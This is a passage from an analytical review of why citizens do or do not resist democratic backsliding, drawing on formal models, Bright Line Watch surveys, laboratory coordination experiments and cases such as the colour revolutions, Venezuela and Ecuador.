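A leader's own party can face a similar choice. Grillo and colleagues also review a model by Hollyer and co-authors in which party members who could remove their leader hesitate to do so if he is charismatic, because he is their best chance of winning the next election.

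### When bystanders turn on the defenders

Some people who tolerate a breach also resent those who fight it. If a leader fills a court with loyalists and the opposition responds with boycotts and marches, many people may blame the opposition for the disruption. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models a population in which three behaviours compete. Disruptors commit breaches, defenders confront them, and non-punishers let disruptors off while penalising defenders. Behaviour that brings votes, approval or access to office spreads, as if people copied whoever was doing well.

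Topaz assumes that defenders would beat disruptors if those were the only two groups. But non-punishers do better than defenders, because they avoid the effort of constant vigilance. In one version of the model, disruptors do better than non-punishers, so the three behaviours compete like rock, paper and scissors. Defenders drive out the disruptors, non-punishers then replace the defenders, and disruptors return when few people are left to stop them. Depending on the payoffs, these swings either keep growing or settle into a stable mixture.

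In the other version, non-punishers and disruptors can each spread in a population of the other, and defenders may disappear permanently. Suppose a few defenders grow at a rate of 1 among disruptors and shrink at a rate of 1 among non-punishers, while a few disruptors grow at a rate of 1 among non-punishers. By Topaz's formula, defenders die out if a few non-punishers grow among disruptors at a rate of only 0.5, half the defenders' rate.

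The cycle is less durable in small populations. In simulations with 1,000 actors, non-punishers vanished first in 74% of runs, and defenders took over completely in 73%. When lost behaviours could return, as they might when newcomers enter politics, disruptors held a majority between 19% and 45% of the time in populations of 1,000 or more.

There is evidence for both halves of the non-punishers' behaviour, excusing the leader and punishing his critics. Topaz cites an American experiment in which people were more supportive of policies that erode democratic norms when their own party held power. This difference more than doubled among people first asked to list ways the other party threatened them. Other studies show that violent protest can reduce support for a movement. But nobody has directly tested whether the people who excuse a leader are the same people who punish his critics. The evidence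 of a backlash also mostly concerns violence and incivility, and may not apply to lawsuits and peaceful marches.

### A reformer or a closet autocrat?

The voters in Svolik's model can recognise a breach, but real rulers usually offer a justification for one. After PiS came to power in Poland in 2015, it began replacing senior judges. Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, shows why many Poles could see this as an overdue reform. Poland had hardly vetted its judges for collaboration with the communist secret police, partly because the Constitutional Tribunal had struck down laws that would have allowed it. When protesters chanting "Constitution!" interrupted a speech by President Andrzej Duda in 2018, he replied that most people on the Polish coast felt threatened by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law.

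A politician who sincerely wanted to clear communists out of the courts would have replaced judges, and so would one who wanted courts that couldn't stop him. In *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025) model citizens who can't tell which kind of leader they have.

Grillo and colleagues give a simplified version. The leader proposes a reform of size *r*, between 0 and 1, which lets him move policy the same distance. The voter's ideal policy is *b*. There is a probability *a* that he is a closet autocrat, who would use the reform to gain further power at an extra cost to her of *r*². If she keeps him, she expects to lose

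(*r* − *b*)² + *ar*².

If she replaces him with a challenger who leaves policy at 0, she loses *b*². She therefore keeps him if

(*r* − *b*)² + *ar*² ≤ *b*², or *r* ≤ 2*b*/(1 + *a*).

With *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the largest reform she accepts is 0.5. The sincere reformer and the closet autocrat both want the largest reform they can get, so both propose 0.5, and she learns nothing from the proposal. If he is sincere, she loses 0.04, less than the 0.09 she would have lost under the challenger. If he is an autocrat, she loses 0.29.

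Her line is perfectly clear, but the autocrat stays just inside it. If she becomes more suspicious and *a* rises to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.4.

A voter who wants more change accepts a larger reform. If *b* rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and *a* stays at 0.2, the limit rises to about 0.67. Grillo and colleagues describe the effect of *b* in two contradictory ways, but Nalepa's account of the original model is consistent with the formula. She reports that a closet autocrat is more likely to win re-election when voters are further from the challenger.

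Unlike the original model, the simplified version allows for Svolik's explanation. If *a* is 1, the voter knows that the leader is an autocrat but still accepts a reform of up to 0.3 because she likes his policies. Nalepa says that the original model rules this out by assuming that voters always care more about democracy than about policy. She stated her disagreement with Svolik bluntly in a talk that The Stanford Daily reported under the headline *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says*.

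Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland clearly supported their model. Nalepa's survey evidence is harder to interpret. She finds that people strongly committed to the rule of law could still support PiS, particularly if they saw the judicial reform as part of a reckoning with communism. But she also finds the polarisation among politicians that Svolik's theory requires. Partisans may also believe the innocent explanation for a breach because they want to, in which case they are partly accepting the breach and partly failing to recognise it.

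The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that even professionals who set out to defend democracy often disagree about whether it is under threat. Their institutions prepare them for violent takeovers and other obvious dangers, but they find it harder to interpret dangers that take a legal form.

### False alarms

Voters who can't judge a reform for themselves could listen to warnings from the opposition, but an opposition party has a reason to exaggerate because it may get into government by bringing the leader down. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Miller in which the opposition sees imperfect evidence of a power grab and can call people into the streets. If the protesters overthrow the leader, the opposition takes his place.

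Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader is planning a power grab, the opposition always raises the alarm when he is, and people will act if they think there is at least a 40% chance that an alarm is true. If the opposition never raises false alarms, people respond every time. If it also raises the alarm half the time when nothing is wrong, only one alarm in three is true, so people stay at home even when the leader is planning a power grab.

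A good chance of winning the next election gives an opposition less reason to raise a false alarm and a leader less reason to seize power. Miller therefore finds that democracy is stable only if elections are competitive.

Miller also finds that democracy can become less stable when people are readier to mobilise in its defence. Their readiness tempts the opposition to raise more false alarms, and a leader who expects an uprising whatever he does has less reason to obey the rules. The coordination school usually treats readiness to resist as a protection, but it can do harm if people have to rely on interested parties to tell them when to resist.

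People might trust independent watchdogs more if they could tell which ones are independent. In *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*, from the University of Chicago, Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo give the example of media fact checks of Donald Trump, which did not stop him from making false statements. In their model, citizens hear of a controversy and must decide whether it is serious enough to act on.

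Honest watchdogs may not regain people's trust by being more careful. Suppose people hear 30 warnings from honest watchdogs and 20 from malicious ones, and can't tell them apart. If the honest watchdogs wait for stronger evidence and issue only 10, the share of warnings that are malicious rises from 40% to about 67%.

Emergencies make leaders' motives especially hard to judge, because a sincere leader may also need to impose restrictions. Jelnov and Senkov, in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, model a leader who can respond to a crisis with a restrictive policy. An opposition that protests whatever the leader does can deter a would-be dictator, but it can also make him harder to recognise, because people can learn little about his motives from its protests.

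### Profiting from a threat

A leader may even become more popular by threatening a breach and then stopping short. Grillo and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato in which voters judge a leader partly against what they had expected from him. When he attacks the checks on his power, they expect worse from him, so they feel relieved if he then does something milder.

For example, suppose voters want policy to stay at 0, and a policy *x* costs them *x*². The leader frees himself from a constraint that had kept policy at 0. Voters think there is a 60% chance that he will now go all the way to 1 and a 40% chance that he will stop at 0.5, so they expect to lose 0.7. He stops at 0.5, and they lose 0.25. They are worse off than if he had done nothing, but they lose 0.45 less than they expected. If their relief counts for as much as the policy itself, he ends up 0.2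 better off than if he had left the constraint in place. He gains as long as relief counts for more than about 56% as much as policy.

Grillo and Prato find that stronger democratic values can encourage such attacks, because voters who are more afraid are also more relieved. They also find that polarisation can discourage such attacks, because voters who care mainly about policy are less moved by the threat and the relief. Svolik predicts the opposite effect of polarisation.

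It also makes retreats harder to interpret. Orbán dropped his internet tax after mass protests, and the coordination school can reasonably count this as a success. But a leader who had planned to abandon part of a proposal would also wait for people to become alarmed before giving way. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether the leader ended up with more than he had before the threat, and whether he ended up more popular.

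### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A country where nobody protests looks much the same under all three explanations, but each predicts something different about what people believe and how they would respond to new information.

| What researchers could observe | People can't coordinate | People accept the breach | People can't recognise the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a confidential survey | It is a breach, and I would resist if enough others did | It is a breach, but I still prefer this leader | It is a reform, or I'm not sure |
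| Votes in a secret ballot with one challenger | Against the leader | For the leader | For the leader, until his aims become clear |
| Response to news that many others want to resist | More people resist | Little change | Little change, unless people treat others' opinions as evidence |
| Response to private proof of the leader's aims | Little change | Little change | Support falls |
| Response to a challenger with more appealing policies | Little change | Support falls | Support may fall |
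| Response to a breach that everyone sees | Resistance rises suddenly | Mainly the leader's opponents react | Support falls only if the breach reveals his aims |

Confidential surveys can test for hidden opposition. In a list experiment, researchers ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to an unpopular opinion. Svolik cites such experiments that put genuine support for Vladimir Putin at around 80% in early 2015. If that figure is right, most Russians at the time were not waiting for a signal to resist.

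But people can sincerely support a leader without knowing what they are supporting. Grillo and colleagues discuss a 2024 model by Gratton and Lee in which voters want an authoritarian leader when they face a serious danger, such as an invasion, and a liberal one otherwise. Once in power, the authoritarian leader can censor the news so that voters keep believing in the danger. A list experiment would record their support as genuine, although many of them would withdraw it if they saw uncensored news.

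The candidate-choice experiments are good evidence that some people accept breaches. Respondents could reject an undemocratic candidate on their own, and many didn't, even though they had recognised the same practices as undemocratic. However, they learned nothing about the candidate's longer-term aims, which voters are unsure about in Chiopris and colleagues' model. A better test would give some supporters of a real leader strong private evidence that he planned to entrench himself. Supporters who then deserted him had probably misjudged him, while those who believed the evidence and stayed had accepted the breach.

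Polarisation is a poor way to distinguish the two explanations, because it helps the incumbent under both. A wider gap between the parties helps an undemocratic leader in Svolik's model because voters fear the other side more. It also helps a closet autocrat in Chiopris and colleagues' model because voters tolerate a larger reform to avoid the challenger. Magyar's victory in Hungary fits both models, because conservative voters could remove Orbán without electing someone from the left.

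Most countries probably contain people of all three kinds, and those who accept a breach make coordination harder for everyone else. Suppose resistance needs 50 out of every 100 people. If 30 accept the breach and another 15 think it is a reform, then 50 of the remaining 55 must act, or about 91%. If the leader's plans then leak and convince those 15 that it is a breach, 50 of 70 must act, or about 71%. An uprising after the leak would look from outside like people rallying to a bright line. Researchers could tell the difference only if they had asked people, before and after the leak, what they thought of the leader and what they expected from each other.

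## Do citizens agree on what counts as a breach?

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has asked people some of these questions since 2017. In an article on its first six surveys, Carey and colleagues turn Weingast's theory into a test for what they call a compound consensus. People must agree both that a principle is essential and that someone has violated it.

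It is harder for citizens to agree both that a limit is essential and that a ruler has broken it than to agree on either point alone. Suppose 85% of people think a limit is essential and 50% think the president has broken it. At most 50% can hold both views, and the share could be as low as 35% if everyone who doesn't think the limit is essential thinks he broke it.

### What Americans think is essential

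The surveys use 27 democratic principles, such as that government agencies don't punish political opponents. Respondents rated how important each principle is to democracy (not relevant, beneficial, important or essential) and how well the United States meets it (not at all, partly, mostly or fully). Political scientists at American universities answered in six rounds between February 2017 and July 2018. Representative samples of 2,000 to 3,000 members of the public answered in the last four.

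The table gives the share of each group who rated a principle important or essential.

| Principle | Political scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The government prevents political violence by private actors | 92% | 68% |
| The government doesn't interfere with the press | 97% | 73% |
| The government protects unpopular speech | 97% | 79% |
| Agencies don't punish political opponents | 97% | 80% |
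| The government protects peaceful protest | 98% | 82% |
| All adults have an equal opportunity to vote | 96% | 89% |
| Officials face legal sanctions for misconduct | 91% | 84% |
| The executive stays within constitutional limits | 88% | 83% |
| Elections are free from foreign influence | 82% | 83% |

Both groups ranked elections without fraud highest. Carey and colleagues think the gaps at the top of the table help explain why Donald Trump's threats against the press upset journalists and academics more than they upset everyone else.

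Weingast's theory depends more on whether rival groups of citizens agree with each other than on whether they agree with professors, and the results on agreement between rival groups are encouraging. People who approved of Trump's performance as president and people who disapproved differed by less than 10 percentage points on 22 of the 27 principles. Constitutional limits on the executive mattered to 81% of those who approved and 84% of those who disapproved.

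These figures are a generous measure of consensus because they include people who called a principle important but not essential. The statements are also broad enough to hide disagreements. Supporters and opponents differed more on whether courts and Congress should be able to limit the president than on whether he should obey the constitution. A constitutional limit is a poor guide to action if people disagree on who decides whether the president has crossed it. Americans may also mean different things by democracy, as Germans and Poles do, and a list of widely admired principles might not reveal this.

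### What they think has happened

Agreement largely disappeared when Carey and colleagues asked whether the country was living up to the principles. In July 2018 Trump's supporters and opponents were 37 points apart on whether executive power was staying within constitutional limits, though they had differed by only 3 points on how important that principle was. They were more than 30 points apart on several others, including equal voting rights, foreign influence in elections and whether Congress could limit the president.

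The two camps came closest to agreeing on the conduct of officials. Most people in both camps doubted that investigations of officials were free from political interference, and the camps differed by only 5 points. They differed by 6 points on whether officials used public office for private gain and by 12 on whether officials faced sanctions for misconduct. Carey and colleagues conclude that a president runs a greater risk with the public by enriching himself than by undermining the courts. They also note that Trump's approval ratings held steady through several controversies in the summer of 2018 and began to dip only in late August, after news of the criminal cases against his former campaign manager and his personal lawyer.

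That is thin evidence, and the agreement about officials may be weaker than it looks. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that when nearly everyone gives the country a low mark, the two camps can't differ much. The statements also don't specify who is at fault. In 2018 an opponent of Trump who complained of political interference in investigations might have meant that the president was obstructing the inquiry into his campaign's links with Russia, while a supporter might have meant that the inquiry itself was a political attack. Both would agree that someone had broken a rule, but they would protest on opposite sides.

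### Trump's second term

Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the political scientists it surveyed were almost unanimous by early 2026 about a long list of threats to democracy. The survey found that 96% saw a threat in Trump's instruction to his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies, and 94% saw one in immigration officers' disobedience of 96 court orders in Minnesota. But many Republicans, particularly those who considered themselves supporters of Trump more than of the party, approved of the events that worried the experts. People can approve of an act that they think harms democracy, so these answers don't distinguish Republicans who accepted a breach from those who saw none.

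Another part of the same research suggests that people agree more when they don't know whose government they are judging. Bright Line Watch described three imaginary countries by their elections, courts, prosecutors, media, official statistics and civil service, and asked people to rate each from 0 to 100. Democrats, Republicans and experts all put the strong democracy first, the illiberal democracy second and the non-democracy last. Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about the United States. Republicans rated it 64, just below the 68 they gave the imaginary strong democracy, whereas Democrats rated it 45 and the strong democracy 79.

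Even agreement on principles weakened somewhat. Compared with September 2025, fewer Republicans rated free speech or constitutional and judicial limits on the president as important, and fewer Democrats rated preventing political violence as important.

In July 2026 Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists and 2,750 members of the public about elections. The table, from its *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026), shows the share who thought the country mostly or fully met each standard.

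| Standard | Political scientists | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are free of pervasive fraud and manipulation | 81% | 62% | 25% |
| All adults have an equal opportunity to vote | 60% | 56% | 80% |
| Parties and candidates aren't barred for their beliefs | 81% | 33% | 50% |
| All votes have equal impact | 25% | 32% | 39% |
| Elections are free from foreign influence | 58% | 27% | 28% |
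| District boundaries don't favour a party | 4% | 13% | 32% |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed most about fraud, which Republicans were much more likely to see. Democrats were more likely to think that some adults lacked an equal chance to vote. In July 2018, Trump's supporters and opponents were 41 points apart on foreign influence, but later few people in either party thought elections were free of it. Respondents didn't have to name the foreign country or say which party it was helping.

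In 2026, the best candidate for a line shared by Democrats and Republicans was redrawing congressional districts for partisan gain between the usual ten-year revisions, as Texas and then California did. Only 11% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans approved of it. Republican approval had been 52% in September 2025, before many other states took up the idea.

But people applied this principle unevenly in their own states. Where Republicans had tried to redraw the map, 33% of Democrats thought their state's legislative districts were fair, compared with 80% where Democrats had tried. Among Republicans, 86% thought their state's districts were fair where Republicans had tried, compared with 48% where Democrats had. These states differ in other ways, so the attempts may not account for the whole difference. Still, many people who condemn the practice seem not to recognise it, or not to mind it,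 when their own side benefits.

Americans did not agree on whether federal agents crossed a line when they fatally shot Renée Good and Alex Pretti during immigration operations in Minnesota. Bright Line Watch found that about six in ten Republicans approved of each shooting.

### Agreeing on who won

In Fearon's theory, people need to recognise only one breach, a ruler's refusal to hold an election or to leave after losing it. They can't do this if they disagree about who won. In 2020 the share of Republicans who were confident in the national vote count fell from 58% in October to 30% in November, after Trump lost and claimed fraud. An election can therefore fail as a public signal even when officials hold it on time and publish the count.

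Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists and 2,750 members of the public in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. The experts' ratings of American democracy had partly recovered from their fall in early 2025. But the prospect of Republican losses had raised fears that the federal government would interfere with the vote, or that Trump would again call it stolen.

Other polls that month conflicted on what Republicans expected. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Republicans think there will be enough voter fraud* (2026) found that most of them expected enough fraud to decide control of Congress. But Raderstorf and Kaplan's *NEW POLL* (2026), based on a survey of 806 voters, reported that Trump had not convinced even a plurality of Republicans that the election would be fraudulent. Raderstorf and Kaplan write for Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes Trump's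 claims, but YouGov helped conduct their poll too. Question wording probably explains much of this large difference.

*Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) found that after the vote, 81% of people who had voted for Republican candidates, and nearly all who had voted for Democrats, were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately. This is reassuring, though people tend to have more trust in counts closer to home. In July, 73% of Republicans trusted the coming count in their own state, but only 58% trusted the national one. Someone can believe that her own ballot was counted accurately and still think that the other party stole the election elsewhere.

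### Do the experts lean one way?

Political scientists may judge Trump harshly because they dislike his politics. Bright Line Watch protects their anonymity by collecting no demographic data on them, which makes it hard to adjust for any such bias. In the first six surveys, only 8% to 16% of those invited took part, and the people most alarmed about democracy may have been the most likely to answer. Carey and colleagues reply that good telephone polls get even lower response rates, and that the ratings were too stable to be driven by changes in who answered.

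There is also some evidence against a simple party bias among the experts. In 2017 they gave American democracy similar ratings under Republican and Democratic presidents, with 77 for 1985 (Ronald Reagan), 78 for 1995 (Bill Clinton), 75 for 2005 (George W. Bush) and 76 for 2015 (Barack Obama). But hindsight may have softened their views of Reagan and Bush. Democrats in the July 2026 survey rated democracy in 2017 at 63, whereas Democrats at the time rated it at 56.

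The experts' forecasts provide a better test. In July 2026 they rated American democracy at 60 and predicted its rating in 2032 depending on who won the 2028 presidential election. They expected 72 under a Democrat, 67 under a Republican without Trump's endorsement and 49 under a Republican with it. The gap between the two Republicans was 18 points, compared with only 5 between the Democrat and the Republican without the endorsement. Any bias the experts have therefore seems to be mostly about Trump, though their critics and defenders can still disagree about whether their view of him is justified.

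The experts' views on particular measures are harder to interpret. They overwhelmingly disapproved of redrawing districts mid-decade, which both parties had done. They favoured statehood for Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, which would probably help Democrats, but opposed adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea popular on the left. Most thought the court had helped democracy by striking down Trump's tariffs and by upholding birthright citizenship. Both rulings were defeats for the administration, so a fair-minded expert and a partisan one could have given the same answers.

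Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, collects several other assessments that show a decline in 2025. Bright Line Watch's *Our Work* describes an early 2026 survey in which federal judges, lawyers and law professors perceived a significant erosion of the rule of law. These sources help guard against the quirks of one panel, but less against a bias that educated professionals share. Bright Line Watch has found that its experts are too pessimistic when they forecast bad events, and it now adjusts their forecasts to compensate.

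The experts' bias matters less to Weingast's theory than to the debate about Trump, because the partisan gap comes from the public's answers and doesn't depend on the experts'. But if the experts are wrong that a breach has occurred, people who don't see one are right, and their inaction isn't evidence of a failure to coordinate.

### Loyalty or belief

People may also answer surveys in ways that show support for their party. Supporters of both parties have consistently rated American democracy higher when their own party held the White House. Carey and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Democrats who thought it too risky to give presidents more power rose from 66% under Barack Obama to 87% under Trump, while the share of Republicans fell from 82% to 65%. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found that confidence in fair elections changes with which party holds the presidency.

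Loyalty can't explain everything, however. Republicans became less willing to approve of mid-decade redistricting while their own party was pursuing it. They also became less likely than in 2019 to think it appropriate for the Justice Department to investigate political opponents, although Trump's Justice Department had prosecuted two of his best-known critics. (Their growing belief in election fraud is no help here, since Trump was urging them to believe in it.)

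Evidence from other countries also suggests that more than loyalty is at work. Respondents to the three-wave Polish survey did not significantly change their standards when power changed hands, though loyal partisans might have been expected to. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* describes studies in the United States and Brazil by John Carey and Brendan Nyhan, two of the political scientists behind Bright Line Watch. Warning people in advance about false claims of fraud, and explaining how officials protect the vote, increased their confidence in the results. This information should have made little difference if people had only been expressing loyalty to their side.

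The Brazilian evidence is about trust in elections, and the Polish evidence is about choices between candidates. Both measure a compound consensus less directly than the American surveys do, but they suggest that what people judge to be a breach depends on more than party.

An insincere answer can still do harm. A Republican who privately thinks the president has broken the constitution, but denies it to pollsters and neighbours, makes other Republicans who share her doubts more likely to think they are alone (pluralistic ignorance). A survey full of such loyal answers would be a poor measure of belief but a fairly good measure of what people hear from each other, which they have to rely on when deciding whether to resist.

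### Agreement that people don't know about

Even sincere agreement may be useless if people don't know about it. Respondents to the questions about principles gave their own opinions and weren't asked to guess anyone else's. A Democrat may not know that 81% of Trump's supporters said in 2017 that constitutional limits on the executive mattered. If she thinks the figure is 30%, she has little reason to expect their help, and a compound consensus could exist without anyone acting on it.

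A widely reported survey might help by showing each party what the other thinks. But its results would have to become common knowledge, and few polls get that much attention.

The surveys are therefore better at ruling out a bright line than at finding one. When a president's supporters and opponents are 37 points apart on whether he is keeping within the constitution, publicizing their opinions will mostly show them that they disagree. When they agree, as they do about redistricting, researchers would also have to ask each side how it expects the other to respond in order to identify a bright line.

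## Does a clear breach bring resistance? Experiments and cases

In a laboratory, researchers can show everyone exactly what a leader has done and then count who resists. When they survey the public, they can't control what people know about a ruler or about each other.

### Weingast's game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had 378 students at an American and an Australian university play Weingast's game for money in 42 sessions, and compared them with 144 people from an earlier study. One person played the leader and two others each played a group of citizens. The payoffs were the ones used earlier to explain the model.

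In the first ten rounds, both citizens resisted 69% of leaders' attempts to abuse them both. A leader gets 12 if the abuse succeeds and nothing if it fails, so at that rate he averages 3.7, compared with 6 for leaving everyone alone. Leaders soon learned this, and after the tenth round 95.5% of all abuses were divide and conquer.

Divide and conquer was much harder to stop. The table shows how often leaders abused someone in the later rounds.

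| | New partners every round | Same partners for 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can't communicate | 92.5% | 67.4% |
| Citizens can send each other private messages | 75.3% | under 45% |

The messages were only non-binding yes-or-no answers about whether the sender intended to resist, but they worked about as well as playing 50 rounds with the same partners. The message that mattered came from the citizen the leader was paying. If she didn't say she would resist, both citizens resisted at most 4% of the time. If both said they would resist, both did 48% to 70% of the time, depending on the version of the game.

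Repeated play deterred leaders less than Weingast's theory would suggest. In the version closest to his repeated game, partners stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, and each round had a one in eight chance of being the last. This is like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 1/4 that his trigger strategies require. Without messages, leaders still abused someone 87.9% of the time, which was not significantly less than with strangers. This version had only six sessions, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the students clearly didn't reach the equilibrium in which the leader leaves everyone alone.

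One reason was that leaders took revenge. In nine eight-round games, the leader abused someone again after only the paid citizen had resisted the first abuse. In eight of those games, the leader made her the next victim. Cason and Mui then reshuffled the citizens' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8% in the later rounds. Divide and conquer earns the leader 8 if it succeeds. Ignoring any effect on future rounds, it stops being worthwhile when both citizens resist 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate reached with hidden identities.

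Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, found that citizens sent different messages when the leader could read them, and that leaders used those messages to choose their victims.

In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced each player with a small group that had to decide together. Leaders abused people, and citizens resisted, just as often as when each player was a single student. This is some evidence that single students can stand in for organised groups such as parties or unions in these experiments.

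Every abuse in these games was unmistakable, and the players learned all the choices and payoffs after each round. Because clarity never varied, the experiments can't show how much it helps, but they do show that it isn't enough to ensure joint resistance. Students usually resisted together if an abuse hurt them both, and usually didn't if one of them profited.

The students could agree on what the leader had done, but they lacked the other part of a bright line, a shared rule that made it wrong. The instructions neutrally described "Person 1" choosing one of four "earnings squares" and did not label any choice a violation. Adding a rule against some choices might have produced more resistance, particularly from the citizens who were paid to stay quiet.

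### Blurring the line

Experiments on climate agreements do vary how clearly people can see a line. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014), groups of ten students bought poker chips for a common pool. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1, and every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15.

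Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be any value in a range centred on 150.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
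| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain, and 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sudden collapse between the second row and the third. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 she gets back. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to her. If the range is 20, the chance falls by only a twentieth, worth €0.75, so she would rather leave the buying to others. The benefit equals the cost at a range of about 15.8. As the range widens past that point, the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting each other no longer helps the players.

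So a blurred line can make people unsure of each other, and it can also remove their reason to act, because no one person's contribution is likely to be decisive. The last column of the table suggests that it also makes promises less reliable, which is worrying because Cason and Mui's citizens depended on them so much.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that cooperation survived uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be but collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain. If politics works similarly, a ruler's opponents could disagree about how bad his dictatorship would be and still cooperate, as long as they agreed on where it began.

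Groups can miss even a clear threshold if it requires too large a contribution. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people into groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens, most of which they would lose if their group contributed too little over ten rounds. Groups that knew they needed 100 tokens, half their total, always succeeded. Groups that knew they needed 150 succeeded only 64% of the time. Of the groups that knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150.

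Other groups began with an uncertain threshold that averaged 100, then learned halfway through that it was about 150. They then gave much more, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150, depending on how precise the warning was. Like the citizen in the ten-step example who understands the ruler's plans at the fifth step, these groups had better information than before but less time to use it.

These results apply best to uncertainty about how many protesters it takes to stop a ruler, or how many more steps he can take before people can no longer remove him. They apply less well to disagreement about what counts as a breach. Everyone in a group heard the same range, so the players shared the same uncertainty, whereas the Americans in Bright Line Watch's surveys are often sure of opposite things. A climate threshold is also fixed, while a ruler can see which line his opponents have settled on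 and stop just short of it, or pay some of them to go home.

A more direct test would repeat Weingast's game but give each citizen her own unreliable report of what the leader did. If the coordination school is right, resistance should fall even when both reports are correct, because neither citizen could be sure that the other had received a correct report.

### Stolen elections

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from four revolutions in formerly communist countries. In Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, people widely believed that the government had falsified a national election. Crowds protested, and the opposition soon took power. In *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions* (2007), Tucker argues that the fraud solved a coordination problem for people who had put up with abusive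 governments for years.

Those abuses usually reached people one at a time. Tucker retells a journalist's story about a Moscow driver who refused to pay a traffic policeman a $100 bribe and insisted on going to the police station, where he had to pay the station commander $200. A stolen national election, by contrast, affects everyone at once. Each person can expect others to protest, which makes it safer for her to join. Protesters also have a clear goal, because reversing the fraud would remove the government, and a deadline, because the supposed winner will soon take office.

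Tucker therefore expects more protest when people think fraud changed the winner than when they think it only increased the winner's margin. He also expects more when people are more certain that fraud occurred. Little and colleagues' model also explains why protests after elections so often centre on reports of fraud.

In November 2000 a bodyguard of Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, released secret recordings that seemed to implicate Kuchma in large kickbacks and possibly in the murder of a journalist. Over the next three years, the opposition never got more than about 50,000 people onto the streets of Kyiv. The stolen election of 2004 brought out hundreds of thousands, although most people would probably consider murder worse than fraud. We would expect this if people respond to how well an abuse helps them coordinate, and not only to how bad it is. However, the opposition had also spent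 those years preparing for the election, so it was better organised by 2004.

Protest succeeded in all four of Tucker's cases, and he acknowledges that many governments have stolen elections without provoking protest. Others have provoked it and survived. Belarusians protested after the election of March 2006 but failed to overturn the result. In August 2020 they protested in far larger numbers, and Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power by having the police beat and arrest thousands of them.

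Venezuela in 2024 is an even harder case for the theory. The opposition collected tally sheets from most of the country's voting machines and put them online, where anyone could see that its candidate had won by a wide margin. Few election thefts have been so well documented. Protests followed, but Nicolás Maduro's security forces put them down, and he began a new term in January 2025.

In all four of the successful revolutions, the army and police held back from attacking the crowds, which may be the more important difference. A large enough crowd can persuade soldiers to hold back, as in Tyson and Smith's model, so the fraud may still have mattered by producing the crowd. But the crowds in Minsk were huge too. Stolen elections seem to bring people into the streets much more reliably than they lead to the ruler's removal.

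### Leaders who tried to take more power and failed

Executive aggrandizement is seldom as clear a breach as a stolen election, and researchers disagree about how often it succeeds. Williamson, Akor and Edgell, in *Democracy in Trouble* (2024), cite a study by Boese and colleagues which found that democracy survived fewer than a quarter of backsliding episodes between 1900 and 2019. But *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) reports that democracies that backslid between 1920 and 2019 survived more often than they broke down.

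The disagreement probably comes largely from different definitions of backsliding. Suppose 100 democracies decline a little, 20 of them go on to decline a lot, and 15 of those collapse. The survival rate is 85% if we count every decline and 25% if we count only the serious ones. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for judging the danger of a new media law, and the second for judging the danger once a president has captured the courts.

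Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, think researchers have made takeovers look too likely by focusing on countries like Turkey and Venezuela. They compare those two with three other countries where leaders tried to expand their powers. In Thailand the army removed Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, in Bolivia Evo Morales resigned under military pressure in 2019, and in Ecuador Rafael Correa left office normally in 2017.

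They argue that the opposition's choices helped decide these outcomes. Oppositions that tried only to block particular measures gained time until the next election, while those that tried to force the leader out early, through a coup, a boycott or a ban on his party, usually made things worse. At one protest in Ecuador, the crowd chanted for Correa to go, and the mayor leading the protest replied that they would have to remove him at the ballot box.

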